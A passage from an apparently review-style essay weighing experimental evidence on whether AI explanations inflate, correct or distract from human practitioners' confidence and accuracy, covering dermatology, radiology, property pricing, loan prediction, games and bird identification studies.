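It is also unclear whether the clinicians had become more confident in their own judgement or in the AI's. They rated their confidence after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and their trust in the AI rose at the same time. A dermatologist who finds the explanation convincing will be surer of a diagnosis she shares with the AI, and will report this as confidence in her own diagnosis. If the explanations had made clinicians more confident in themselves relative to the AI, we would expect them to overrule it more often. Instead, the share of diagnoses that differed from the AI's fell from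 22.9% to 20.5%. The clinicians may also have accepted more of its mistakes, although that difference could be due to chance.

Chanda and colleagues grouped clinicians by how much they used dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument), from rare use to regular use combined with scientific work on it. Explanations tended to improve accuracy more, relative to plain AI advice, for clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely performed dermoscopy were the most accurate group with plain advice and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The explanations used specialist dermoscopy terms, which may have helped only clinicians who already knew them. Because this result is about accuracy, it does not show whose confidence rose too far, or whether experienced people are more prone to overconfidence.

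The biggest weakness is the order of the rounds. Every clinician saw the plain advice before the explanations, on the same lesions. By the third round they had diagnosed each lesion twice and seen the AI's verdict on it once. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same, but people can find an image familiar without consciously remembering it, and a familiar image is likely to seem easier to judge. Confidence might therefore have risen in the third round even without explanations. Giving half the clinicians the plain advice again in that round would have shown how much confidence rose from repetition alone.

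The explanations also came with statements about the strength of the evidence, so they may have raised clinicians' confidence partly by showing how certain the AI was. This probably accounts for only a little of the rise, because confidence also rose when clinicians could see that the AI's evidence was weak. Average confidence went from 7.54 to 7.82 when the evidence was strong and from 7.47 to 7.69 when it was weak.

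In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with plain AI advice and then again with explanations, while tracking their eye movements. This time explanations improved balanced accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain had no detectable correlation with years of experience.

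The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The AI was more accurate, the dermatologists only had to diagnose, and the display showed only the explanation the AI rated most certain, whereas the earlier display showed them all. Because the dermatologists did not rate their confidence, the study cannot show whether their confidence rose more than their accuracy. But if a better explanation makes doctors more accurate, some extra confidence is justified. The follow-up also kept the fixed order, so the improvement may be partly due to practice.

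Results from outside medicine are mixed. Explanations raised confidence but not accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and lowered practitioners' self-confidence in *Knowing (Not) to Know*.

### What advice does to confidence without an explanation

Two studies from 2026 found larger or more frequent changes in confidence. Neither compared explained with unexplained advice, so they are not evidence about the effect of explanations, though they could easily be mistaken for it.

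*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten radiology residents in Romania read 112 mammography examinations. The residents were doctors but beginners at this task, with between 3 and 12 months' experience of breast imaging. They placed each breast in one of five BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they reviewed the same images alongside the AI's output and their own earlier answers, and could change either the category or the confidence rating.

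Residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They changed at least one of the two in 24.3%. In 14.6% they changed only their confidence, so an experiment that recorded only diagnoses would have missed most of these changes. When confidence changed, it rose more often than it fell.

The residents' readings also improved somewhat. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents classified 72.0% as suspicious before seeing the AI's output and 82.3% afterwards. This suggests that part of their added confidence was justified, although the readings were compared with expert opinion rather than biopsy results.

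The AI rated the level of suspicion from none to high and marked the areas that prompted the rating. These marks are a simple form of explanation, but every resident saw them along with the rating, so the study cannot separate their effects. As Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge, it also cannot isolate the effect of the AI, because no residents read the images a second time without the AI. Some residents would probably have changed their confidence anyway after four more weeks of training and another look.

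Marcoccia and colleagues found a much larger change. In five experiments with 3,132 online participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would almost always get wrong. Only some participants could see the model's answers, but everyone could say they didn't know.

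People with access to the AI rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without access. Across the experiments, among people with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

Only one of the five experiments, with 812 participants, measured confidence. Among those with no money at stake, average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, the people without the AI were well calibrated on average, since they got 27.6% of the questions right. Those with the AI got 10.0% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. Other participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. They asked for the AI's advice a little less often and got more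 questions right (17.3%), but their confidence with the AI still averaged 73.5.

Confidence rose here while accuracy fell, but the result has the same ambiguity as the melanoma study. The researchers asked people how confident they were in their answer, and that answer was often the AI's. A participant who copied a colour from the AI and felt 76% sure of it may have overrated the AI without overrating her own memory of the film. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so there is no record of what they would have said alone.

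The experiments also differed from a practitioner's work in two ways that probably made the effect larger. Most participants had little knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer. The researchers made the advice almost always wrong so that following it could not count as sensible delegation. They note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

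These experiments did not compare people who saw only an answer with people who saw the same answer with reasons, so the results cannot show that explanations inflate confidence. But just having an AI's answers available raised average confidence by 46 points, without any deliberate attempt to explain them.

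## The view that explanations correct overconfidence

Researchers who think explanations correct overconfidence start with cases where an explanation surprises its reader, as when the loan officer began to doubt her assessments of new clients. If she had been overconfident, that doubt brings her confidence closer to her accuracy.

The main evidence comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*. Its two experiments randomly varied explanations and measured the self-confidence and accuracy of people who worked in the relevant industries, which few other studies have done.

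### How surprise could lower confidence

The theory behind the experiments comes from the psychologists Ackerman and Thompson, who divide thinking into two levels. At the first level, a person works out an answer, for example by recalling similar loans and weighing income against repayments. At the second, she monitors that work, estimates how likely it is to succeed, and decides whether to stop, think longer or hand the problem to someone else.

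She bases her estimate on cues such as ease and surprise. These cues can mislead her, but people's confidence predicts their accuracy better than chance, and they notice many of their own errors without feedback.

An explanation gives the practitioner more cues, because she compares the AI's method with her own as she reads. If the AI relies on something she had ignored, her own method looks less reliable to her. Von Zahn and colleagues liken this to the illusion of explanatory depth, because reading the AI's logic may prompt people to spell out their own.

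On this theory, people hand over a task mainly because they doubt they can do it themselves, not because they have compared themselves with the AI. A fall in her self-confidence should therefore lead her to delegate more, even if her skill at judging loans and her opinion of the AI stay the same.

The theory also implies that an explanation could make a practitioner lose confidence in a sound judgement. If the AI has learned a coincidental pattern from its training data, its logic may differ from hers because the AI is wrong.

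### What people delegate without explanations

Earlier research suggests that people need help with delegation, especially on hard cases. In an August 2018 experiment reported in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had 449 online participants sort 100 photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. People working alone got 72% right, and the AI got 77%. Those who could delegate any photograph to the AI got 74%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than delegating everything.

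When the photographs were fairly easy, people sensibly delegated the easiest ones least often. But among the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, including some that most people got wrong, difficulty made no detectable difference to how often people delegated.

The researchers then recruited another 453 people and advised some of them to delegate every photograph they weren't certain about. These people delegated much more, but which of the hard photographs they delegated was still unrelated to difficulty. Their accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Fügener and colleagues conclude that the problem was poor self-knowledge, since people were willing to use the AI and followed the advice.

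These were members of the public, and nobody explained the AI to them. But the result shows that a useful explanation would have to make people doubt themselves most on the cases they were likely to get wrong.

### Pricing flats

In the first experiment in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of four flats in large cities. They saw eight features of each flat, such as its living space and year of construction. An estimate counted as right if it was within 10% of the listed price, and the ten agents with the most right answers each received €50.

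The AI used the same eight features and had learned from more than 8,000 listings. All the agents saw its predictions for three example flats, but not the real prices, so they couldn't tell how accurate it was. Only the agents in the explanation group saw the SHAP charts.

The table shows the results for the three flats per agent whose features the agents could see before deciding whether to delegate.

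| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimates the agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Own estimates they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overestimation | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| AI estimates they expected to be right | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Flats delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Agents' mean error on flats they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| AI's mean error on flats they delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
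| Mean error on all flats | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Agents who saw explanations overestimated themselves by 14 points less. The difference came from their lower expectations of themselves, since the small rise in their accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

They also delegated more flats, 54% instead of 41%, and apparently chose better which ones to delegate. If they had only delegated more, with the same average errors on kept and delegated flats as the other group, their overall error would have been about €290,000. It was about €184,000, so most of the improvement seems to have come from which flats they delegated. However, averages in euros depend heavily on a few badly mispriced, expensive flats, and the fall in error on delegated flats was only marginally significant.

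The agents would still have done better to delegate every flat to the AI, which had a mean error of €113,524 on its own. Giving each flat to whichever of the agent or the AI would price it more accurately would have reduced the mean error to €92,450.

It is less certain that lower self-confidence caused the extra delegation. Von Zahn and colleagues estimate that better calibration accounts for about 23% of the rise in delegation and 38% of the improvement on flats the agents kept, though the second figure is very imprecise (95% interval 21% to 133%). A separate analysis attributes about 31% of the extra delegation to greater trust in the AI, but finds no sign that trust helped agents choose the right flats. The researchers varied only the explanations, not confidence or trust separately, so these shares come from statistical models.

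The theory also claims that people delegate because they doubt themselves, not because the AI looks better by comparison. This is hard to test here too, because agents without explanations expected the AI to beat them by about 10 points, while agents with explanations expected it to beat them by 25. Either self-doubt or the wider gap could have led the agents with explanations to delegate more.

### Whether the agents had learned to price flats

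Agents who saw the charts made smaller errors on the flats they kept. They might have learned from the AI which features matter, in which case better self-knowledge would explain little of the difference.

The fourth flat, which agents had to keep or delegate before seeing its features, helps separate these possibilities. Any skill they had learned from the charts should have helped with this flat too.

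It apparently didn't. Explanations reduced the error on kept flats by about €174,000 when agents had seen the features before choosing, but made almost no difference (€718) when they hadn't. The explanations also didn't change how much weight agents gave each feature in their own estimates.

Agents without explanations made errors about €139,000 larger on flats they had inspected and decided to keep than on flats they had kept blind, so they may have been keeping the flats they priced badly. With explanations, agents' errors were about €35,000 smaller on the flats they had inspected than on the blind ones.

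This test is fairly weak, though. Agents kept only 77 flats blind, and the difference between the effects of explanations on inspected and blind flats was only marginally significant, so some learning could have gone unnoticed.

If the charts lowered confidence by revealing an unfamiliar logic, as the theory holds, we would also expect them to change the agents' beliefs about how the AI weighed the features of a flat, but they did not. The agents may have noticed that the AI's method differed from theirs without remembering how, or something else about the charts may have unsettled them.

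### Predicting loan repayments

The second experiment, in April 2025, tested whether the result held in another field and whether explanations lowered confidence on the right cases. The researchers recruited finance and insurance workers through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 77 who saw no explanations and 75 who did. Each participant predicted whether each of 30 borrowers had repaid a loan from the lending site LendingClub. Participants saw six details about each loan, including its purpose and the borrower's income and job title, and knew that half the loans had ended in default.

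The explanations again consisted of SHAP charts and three worked examples, this time with written descriptions of the charts.

Participants without explanations overestimated their accuracy by 11.8 points, and those with explanations by 4.2. Most of this change again came from lower self-confidence, although the fall in overall confidence was only marginally significant on its own (p = 0.067). Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1% of loans, and the accuracy of the combined decisions rose from 63.2% to 66%.

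The ratings for individual loans are the best evidence that explanations improved people's self-knowledge. The table divides the loans by how well an earlier group had predicted them without AI.

| Loans | Earlier group's accuracy | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (70% of loans) | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier (30% of loans) | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

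Confidence fell by 6.5 points on the harder loans and 3.6 on the easier ones, a statistically significant difference. When participants couldn't see a loan's details before choosing, confidence fell by about the same amount for both kinds. Participants therefore seem to have combined what they learned from the explanation with what they saw in the loan's details.

The extra delegation was also significant only on the harder loans, the kind of cases that people in the photograph experiments had failed to hand over. The earlier group had done worse than a coin toss on these loans, so there was much to gain from delegating them.

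But participants were still bad at telling easier loans from harder ones. They were only 2.3 points more confident on the easier loans without explanations and 5.2 points more confident with them, whereas the earlier group's accuracy on the two kinds had differed by 34 points. Explanations also increased participants' underconfidence on the easier loans from about 11 points to about 14, measured against the earlier group's accuracy.

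### When the AI's logic matches the reader's

The finance workers' confidence barely changed if they thought the AI reasoned much as they did, which gives little support to the other half of the theory, that agreement raises confidence. Von Zahn and colleagues asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how similar the AI's approach was to their own. Many saw a resemblance, and the average rating after reading the explanations was 4.9.

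The researchers divided the explanation group into those who gave a rating of six or seven and those who gave five or less. They compared each subgroup with everyone who had seen no explanation. Almost all the fall in confidence was in the subgroup that gave lower ratings, and the fall was larger on the harder loans.

This suggests that surprise lowers confidence more than agreement raises it. But the lower subgroup included everyone who answered five, which is above the middle of the scale, so some of its members probably thought the AI's approach was quite like their own.

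The subgroups may also have differed in confidence before they read the explanations. Confident people might be more likely to think that a competent AI reasons as they do. The upper subgroup would then have started out more confident than the average participant, and explanations could have lowered its confidence to the comparison group's level without the study showing any change. Similarly, the lower subgroup could have started out less confident, which would account for some of its apparent fall.

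Agreement might have a stronger effect when people encounter it repeatedly. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz found that feature-based explanations can change how people think about a task, but only when explanations of individual predictions confirm what people already believe. They warned that feature-based explanations may reinforce stereotypes. Von Zahn and colleagues now suggest that repeated confirmation may also have raised people's confidence.

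That is a new interpretation of old results, but it fits the way many practitioners would encounter explanations at work. The finance workers read one general account of the AI before they began. A loan officer whose software explains every prediction might see it cite income, as she would have done, dozens of times a week. Even a small rise in confidence each time could add up. Agreement is therefore a plausible but unproven condition for explanations to inflate self-confidence. To test it, researchers would need to show practitioners explanations for each case, vary at random whether those explanations match the practitioners' own reasoning, and track how often they expect to be right.

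### Better self-knowledge or just less confidence

The flat experiment cannot show that agents gained insight into their own ability, because the task was so hard that almost any loss of confidence would have improved their calibration. Agents without explanations expected to get 54% of their estimates right and got 11%. If they had expected to get none right, they would have been off by only 11 points instead of 43. A discouraging remark from the researchers might have improved calibration as much as the SHAP charts did.

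The task also differed from an agent's normal work. Agents had to guess a flat's asking price from eight facts, sometimes in a city they may not have known well. They may be much less overconfident about flats they have visited.

The charts may have discouraged agents simply by making pricing look complicated. One showed that the oldest and newest buildings raised the predicted price while those from the 1960s lowered it. Delegation rose most for flats in Munich (37 points) and Berlin (31 points), where the charts showed that the effect of location varied a lot. The researchers suggest that agents may have inferred from this that those cities are hard to price. That would be a sensible reason to delegate even if the AI's logic didn't contradict the agent's.

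The loan experiment partly answers this objection, because pure discouragement should have lowered confidence about equally on all loans, but confidence fell more on the harder ones. Still, the comparison group in each experiment had no charts. A third group, given equally long and complex charts unrelated to the predictions, would have shown whether the content of the explanations mattered.

In the flat experiment, losing confidence was also useful because the AI was much better than the agents. Neither experiment included a misleading explanation or an AI that had learned a false pattern. Suppose that new clients at the loan officer's bank defaulted more often in the AI's training data only because the bank had run one careless marketing campaign. The explanation would accurately show that the AI rates new clients as riskier, and the loan officer might start to doubt her own assessments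 when they were better than the AI's.

Von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can go too far, leading experts to undervalue their abilities and delegate cases they are well suited to handle. They suggest feedback and training in AI to help employees stay as confident as their abilities warrant. *Know Thyself* (Taudien, Walzner and colleagues, 2024), a small exploratory experiment with 51 people, gives some reason to think that skilled practitioners need this most. The experiment measured metacognitive efficiency, which is resolution relative to a person's level of skill. People who performed better at the task needed higher metacognitive efficiency before AI advice improved their results.

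The loan experiment repeated the main findings of the flat experiment in another field, which makes them more credible. But the same researchers ran both and used similar explanations, and the paper came out only in December 2025, so others have had little time to try to replicate it.

### When people can see the AI's answer

Unlike the participants in both experiments, many practitioners see the AI's prediction first and then decide whether to accept it. This could change the effect on confidence.

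In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) had 458 online participants classify 100 photographs in August 2019 and rate their certainty about each answer from 1 to 4. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer, and some saw both its answer and how certain it was, but none saw an explanation.

| Group | Mean certainty when wrong | Mean certainty when right |
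|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.96 | 3.52 |
| AI's answer | 3.23 | 3.63 |
| AI's answer and its certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more certain, especially when they were wrong. They had probably copied some of those wrong answers from the AI, so part of the extra certainty may have been trust in the AI rather than in themselves. Showing how certain the AI was removed most of the increase. Displaying the AI's uncertainty can therefore prevent some overconfidence, even without an explanation of its reasoning.

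An explanation given alongside an answer can also change people's opinion of the AI more than their opinion of themselves. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an online experiment published in June 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's recommendations, and showed some of them an explanation of each recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly linked to a lower chance of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were linked to abandoning right answers more often.

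These links are associations, since the researchers did not vary trust or responsibility separately. But they show how the same explanation could improve one person's judgement of the AI's advice and make another person too willing to accept it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* proposes a distinction that could account for some of the conflicting results. Explanations that make it easy to see how the AI's reasoning differs from the reader's own should help people judge themselves, while those that are merely fluent may give them an illusion of understanding. The loan experiment is consistent with this, but it did not test the distinction directly because nobody in it read a fluent explanation that hid such differences.

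Feedback may matter as much as the kind of explanation. *Enhancing AI Use* analyses 56,000 decisions about whether to delegate a photograph to an AI. People delegated about 20% of photographs when they had no extra information, 25% when they saw the AI's certainty before choosing, and about 18% when they saw afterwards whether the AI had been right. With both, they delegated 29% and chose more effectively. The added benefit of combining the two was statistically clear only in the second half of the photographs, probably because people needed time to learn when to trust the AI's stated certainty. The estate agents and finance workers had no such chance to learn, so it is unknown how long their new doubts would have lasted once they saw which of their own predictions had been right.

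## The view that explanations hurt experts by distracting or misleading them

Explanations could also make a practitioner's decisions worse without changing her opinion of herself. Suppose the loan officer can already guess from a file what the AI will predict. She learns nothing from the explanation, and reading it leaves her less time for the applicant's bank statements. On another file, the AI rightly predicts a default, but its explanation cites a debt that the applicant has already repaid. She notices the mistake, distrusts the prediction and approves the loan.

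Distraction should hurt experts more than novices, because experts have less to learn from an explanation but still have to pay attention to it. It is less clear which group a wrong explanation should hurt more. An expert is more likely to notice the error, but may then reject the AI's advice even if the advice itself is right.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that unwanted explanations do harm. If a system gives people information they didn't want and omits what they did, they may keep seeking clarification, which breaks up their attention. Or they may stop reading the explanations and follow the AI blindly.

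### Building a house with a robot

The main experimental evidence for distraction comes from Paleja and colleagues, who ran two experiments with their Minecraft robot. In one, 48 people with an average age of 22 watched the game without playing. They saw about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten with the short phrase and ten with the decision tree, and answered factual questions along the way.

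People could see for themselves what was happening, and explanations made no detectable difference to how well they knew it. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand how the robot made decisions, and the tree helped more. Only the tree detectably improved their predictions of what the robot would do. So the explanations were informative, at least to people with no other task.

In the other experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 did the building themselves. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each person first built a house of 89 pieces alone, then built it three more times with the robot, once with each kind of display, in random order. The robot gathered materials, made tools and left its spare items in a shared chest, but could not build. For half the participants, the display also showed how the robot inferred what they were doing.

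The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. These labels are based on measured performance, but the researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the data, and those they called experts were young people who were quick at a video game.

Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). This comparison seems to combine the phrase and the tree, and the p-value works out to about 0.04, just under the usual threshold. The researchers plotted adjusted times instead of reporting minutes, so it is hard to judge how much the slowdown would matter.

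Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so even an accurate account of its decisions wasn't worth their attention. Experts were also slower when the display included the robot's inferences about them, which fits this suggestion because they had more to read. But the two groups compared totaled 17 people, so a few unusually quick builders in one group could account for the difference.

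A questionnaire on workload provides some evidence against the idea. Experts overloaded by the explanations would probably have reported more effort, but the researchers found no difference in reported workload between the displays. The questionnaire may have missed a small distraction, since glancing at a chart can take several seconds without feeling like hard work.

The researchers' questionnaires mostly covered the robot and the partnership, and people rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see its decision tree. Experts and novices gave similar answers, so the experts apparently thought better of the robot when they could see the tree, even though they worked more slowly. They may have thought better of themselves too, but the researchers did not measure self-confidence.

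The result may also depend on time pressure. Participants had to finish as quickly as possible, so time spent reading counted against them. A loan officer with an hour for each file could take the time to read the explanation and still make the right decision.

### A smaller experiment with a cooking game

Paleja and colleagues wrote the robot's rules by hand. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) instead tested explanations from an AI that had learned its behaviour through trial and error. The 38 participants played *Overcooked*, a game in which a person and an AI share a cramped kitchen and earn points by serving soup.

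The AI gave 24 participants short updates on what it was about to do, such as picking up an onion. Fourteen read the updates on the screen and ten heard them. The other 14 got no updates. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

| Measure | No explanations | Explanations | p-value | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 114 | 0.136 | −0.51 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 points | 9.3 points | 0.087 | 0.59 |

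The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual results. An effect of half that spread could matter in practice, but neither difference is statistically significant. Calculated from the reported figures, the 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from about 25 points worse with explanations to about 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that explanations lowered scores, and they may have made no difference or helped slightly. Reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 120 people split into two equal groups. Fernandes and Sardinha describe the work as exploratory.

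They also report that the groups reached similar peak scores, and suggest that explanations may have helped people adapt to the AI. But people with explanations may have improved faster because they started lower. If each group improved at a steady rate, the averages in the table imply a gap of about 18 points in the first session and 4 in the last. Explanations might have distracted people at first and then become easier to ignore. The differences could also be due to chance.

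Some details don't fit the distraction account well. The text group had the lowest average score (113, against 116 for those who heard the updates), yet several people in it said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later sessions, so they couldn't have lost time reading them earlier. Fernandes and Sardinha also found no significant differences in workload, although their detailed figures compare only the written and spoken updates.

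The updates may also have misled people. The AI reconsidered its choice at every step of the game, so it sometimes announced one action and then did another. One participant stopped trusting the announcements and began to watch what the AI did instead. People who heard the updates rated their bond with the AI at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none.

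The experiment provides little information about experts. Participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, but nobody tested their skill or compared them with a group of novices. Self-ratings can mislead. In the restaurant game studied by Schaffer and colleagues, for example, people who called themselves familiar with the game were less aware of its state. Fernandes and Sardinha did not measure self-confidence either.

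### When the explanation doesn't match the advice

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) varied whether explanations were right. The study recruited 136 people, mostly through birdwatching and conservation groups and an online platform, and asked them to identify birds. A test on six birds separated 83 experts, who averaged 84%, from 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Only 45 of the 136 had jobs in biology, conservation or the environment, so many of the experts were probably hobbyists.

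Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six. Some participants read a short description of the bird's features, while others saw the three photographs the AI treated as most similar to it. For half the birds, the explanation matched the species the AI named. For the rest, the description contained an error, or at least two of the photographs showed other species.

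| Group | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

The experts therefore did better with the AI than either did alone, even though half the explanations were wrong. Everyone saw an explanation, so this doesn't show that the explanations helped. The experts might have done even better with only the AI's answers.

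The photographs affected experts most when the AI was wrong. In those cases, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when they matched. Three similar photographs of the wrong species seem to have made the wrong answer convincing. An explanation can therefore mislead an expert even when it accurately shows what the AI compared the bird with.

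Mismatched photographs may have helped experts by warning them that something was wrong. In some cases the photographs showed the right species. The AI misidentified one Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers.

The same warning did harm when the AI was right. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 26 percentage points less often when the photographs didn't match it. Among experts the drop was 16 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The overall harm from mismatched explanations therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so a reason to doubt it was often useful, but doubting an AI that is right nine times in ten would usually be a mistake.

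Errors in the written descriptions made little detectable difference in these comparisons. The descriptions were short and often vague enough to fit several species, so people may not have noticed the errors. A wrong explanation can lead an expert to reject good advice only if she reads the explanation closely enough to notice the error.

Across both formats, whether an explanation matched affected non-experts' willingness to accept correct advice more than experts'. With mismatched explanations, non-experts' final accuracy fell from 48.8% to 42.9% for descriptions and from 49.3% to 36.7% for photographs. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, found the same difference between experts and non-experts using another statistical model. But they appear to have analysed the same 136 people, so this is not independent confirmation.

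Experts were also better at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. But the experiment shows little about how explanations affect non-experts in that situation, because non-experts rarely had a right answer to give up. The 53 non-experts got only about 46 of their 636 first answers right.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced primary care physicians were more resistant to its wrong advice. Together with the bird results, this suggests that expertise gives partial protection against misleading explanations.

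Morrison and colleagues did not measure self-confidence. But experts who overrated themselves should have kept their own answers, and the matching photographs instead led experts to abandon right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

### Learning the wrong reason for a right answer

A wrong explanation may also do harm that only appears later. If the advice is correct, following it works, so the person has little reason to question the explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier finding that most people who see correct advice with a flawed explanation try to make sense of the error rather than immediately doubting the advice.

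*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, run from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in August 2024, on what people learn from such explanations. The researchers recruited 186 people in the United States to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and analysed the answers of the 160 who remained after exclusions. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever support their group received, then six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words.

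The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice and wrote the explanations. The researchers checked the advice so that it was always right. For the wrong explanations, they told the model to justify its answer with features of a different style, while mentioning things visible in the picture. They used a language model to score participants' descriptions of the styles, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers.

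| Support (40 people per group) | Right on the 12 buildings | Right afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People shown wrong explanations classified fewer buildings correctly than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), although both groups received perfect advice. Those shown wrong explanations also described the styles less accurately than people who saw only the advice (p = 0.046). Their descriptions scored slightly below those of people who had no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

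The paper's direct comparisons don't establish that the wrong explanations made people worse at classifying buildings on their own, though its summary says they did. In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored about nine points lower than people who had seen correct ones (p = 0.085), and only two points lower than people who had seen advice alone. The group that had seen wrong explanations still did better than it had before the AI helped.

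Every group that had used the AI did worse once it was removed. Performance fell by about 23 points after wrong explanations, 22 after advice alone and 20 after correct explanations, so most of the drop came from losing perfect advice, not from what people had learned from the explanations.

These participants were not experts, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to people who know a subject well. An architect would probably notice if a description of Art Deco wrongly included a Georgian feature. A practitioner is more at risk of being misled when the explanation concerns something she can't easily check, such as how a rare combination of debts affects the risk of default.

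Spitzer and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations can create an illusion of understanding. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not ask people how well they thought they understood the architectural styles or how many buildings they expected to get right. But wrong explanations could plausibly cause overconfidence eventually. A loan officer who learns a false rule from an AI's explanations of correct predictions would see loans turn out as expected, and might take this as proof that the rule works.

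### How to tell the three causes apart

Suppose the loan officer gets 70 files in 100 right with plain advice and expects to get 70. After the bank adds explanations, she gets 64 right but still expects 70. She now overestimates herself by six files, although her self-confidence hasn't changed. Distraction alone could produce this result, so a gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show that explanations have inflated her confidence. Researchers also need to know whether her confidence rose, how long she took and which files she got wrong.

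| Measure | Overconfidence | Lost attention | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in her own answers | Rises by more than her accuracy | Stays about the same while accuracy falls | Changes mainly on files where she applies something false from an explanation |
| Time | The same or shorter, because she feels sure sooner | Longer, or less time for the file itself if she has a deadline | Longer mainly when she notices an error and puzzles over it |
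| Errors | More rejections of right advice | Mistakes of many kinds, especially when she is rushed | Mistakes where an explanation is wrong or makes wrong advice convincing |

An experiment could test these predictions by randomly assigning practitioners to see the same advice without explanations, with accurate explanations, or with explanations that are sometimes wrong. They would give an answer for each file and rate their confidence before seeing the advice, then answer again. If accurate explanations made practitioners more confident in their first answers but no more accurate, and they then rejected more correct advice, that would support the overconfidence account. If the harm appeared only with wrong explanations, misinformation would be the more likely cause.

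Any explanation takes time to read, so a separate comparison should test when practitioners read it. Some could study a general explanation of the AI before a timed set of files, while others kept it beside them as they worked. If the explanation does harm by drawing attention away from the files, reading it in advance should remove most of that harm. The same comparison in the Minecraft experiment would have shown whether the experts lost time because they were reading the tree or because of what they learned from it.

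The experiment should end with some files that practitioners judge without the AI or its explanations. Any harm from distraction should then stop at once, because there are no explanations to read. Inflated confidence and false rules could both persist, but a false rule should cause mistakes mainly on the files it applies to.

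## Whether experience protects people or exposes them

Whether experience protects people depends on whether it means self-rated knowledge, tested knowledge, years in the job or use of AI tools. A loan officer who says she knows credit risk very well may not be the one who scores highest on a test of it, has worked in the job longest or has used AI tools the most.

### Saying one knows a game and knowing it

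Schaffer and colleagues had 529 people from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk play a repeated version of the Diner's Dilemma, a restaurant game. Players who said they knew this kind of game tended to understand it less well than other players did.

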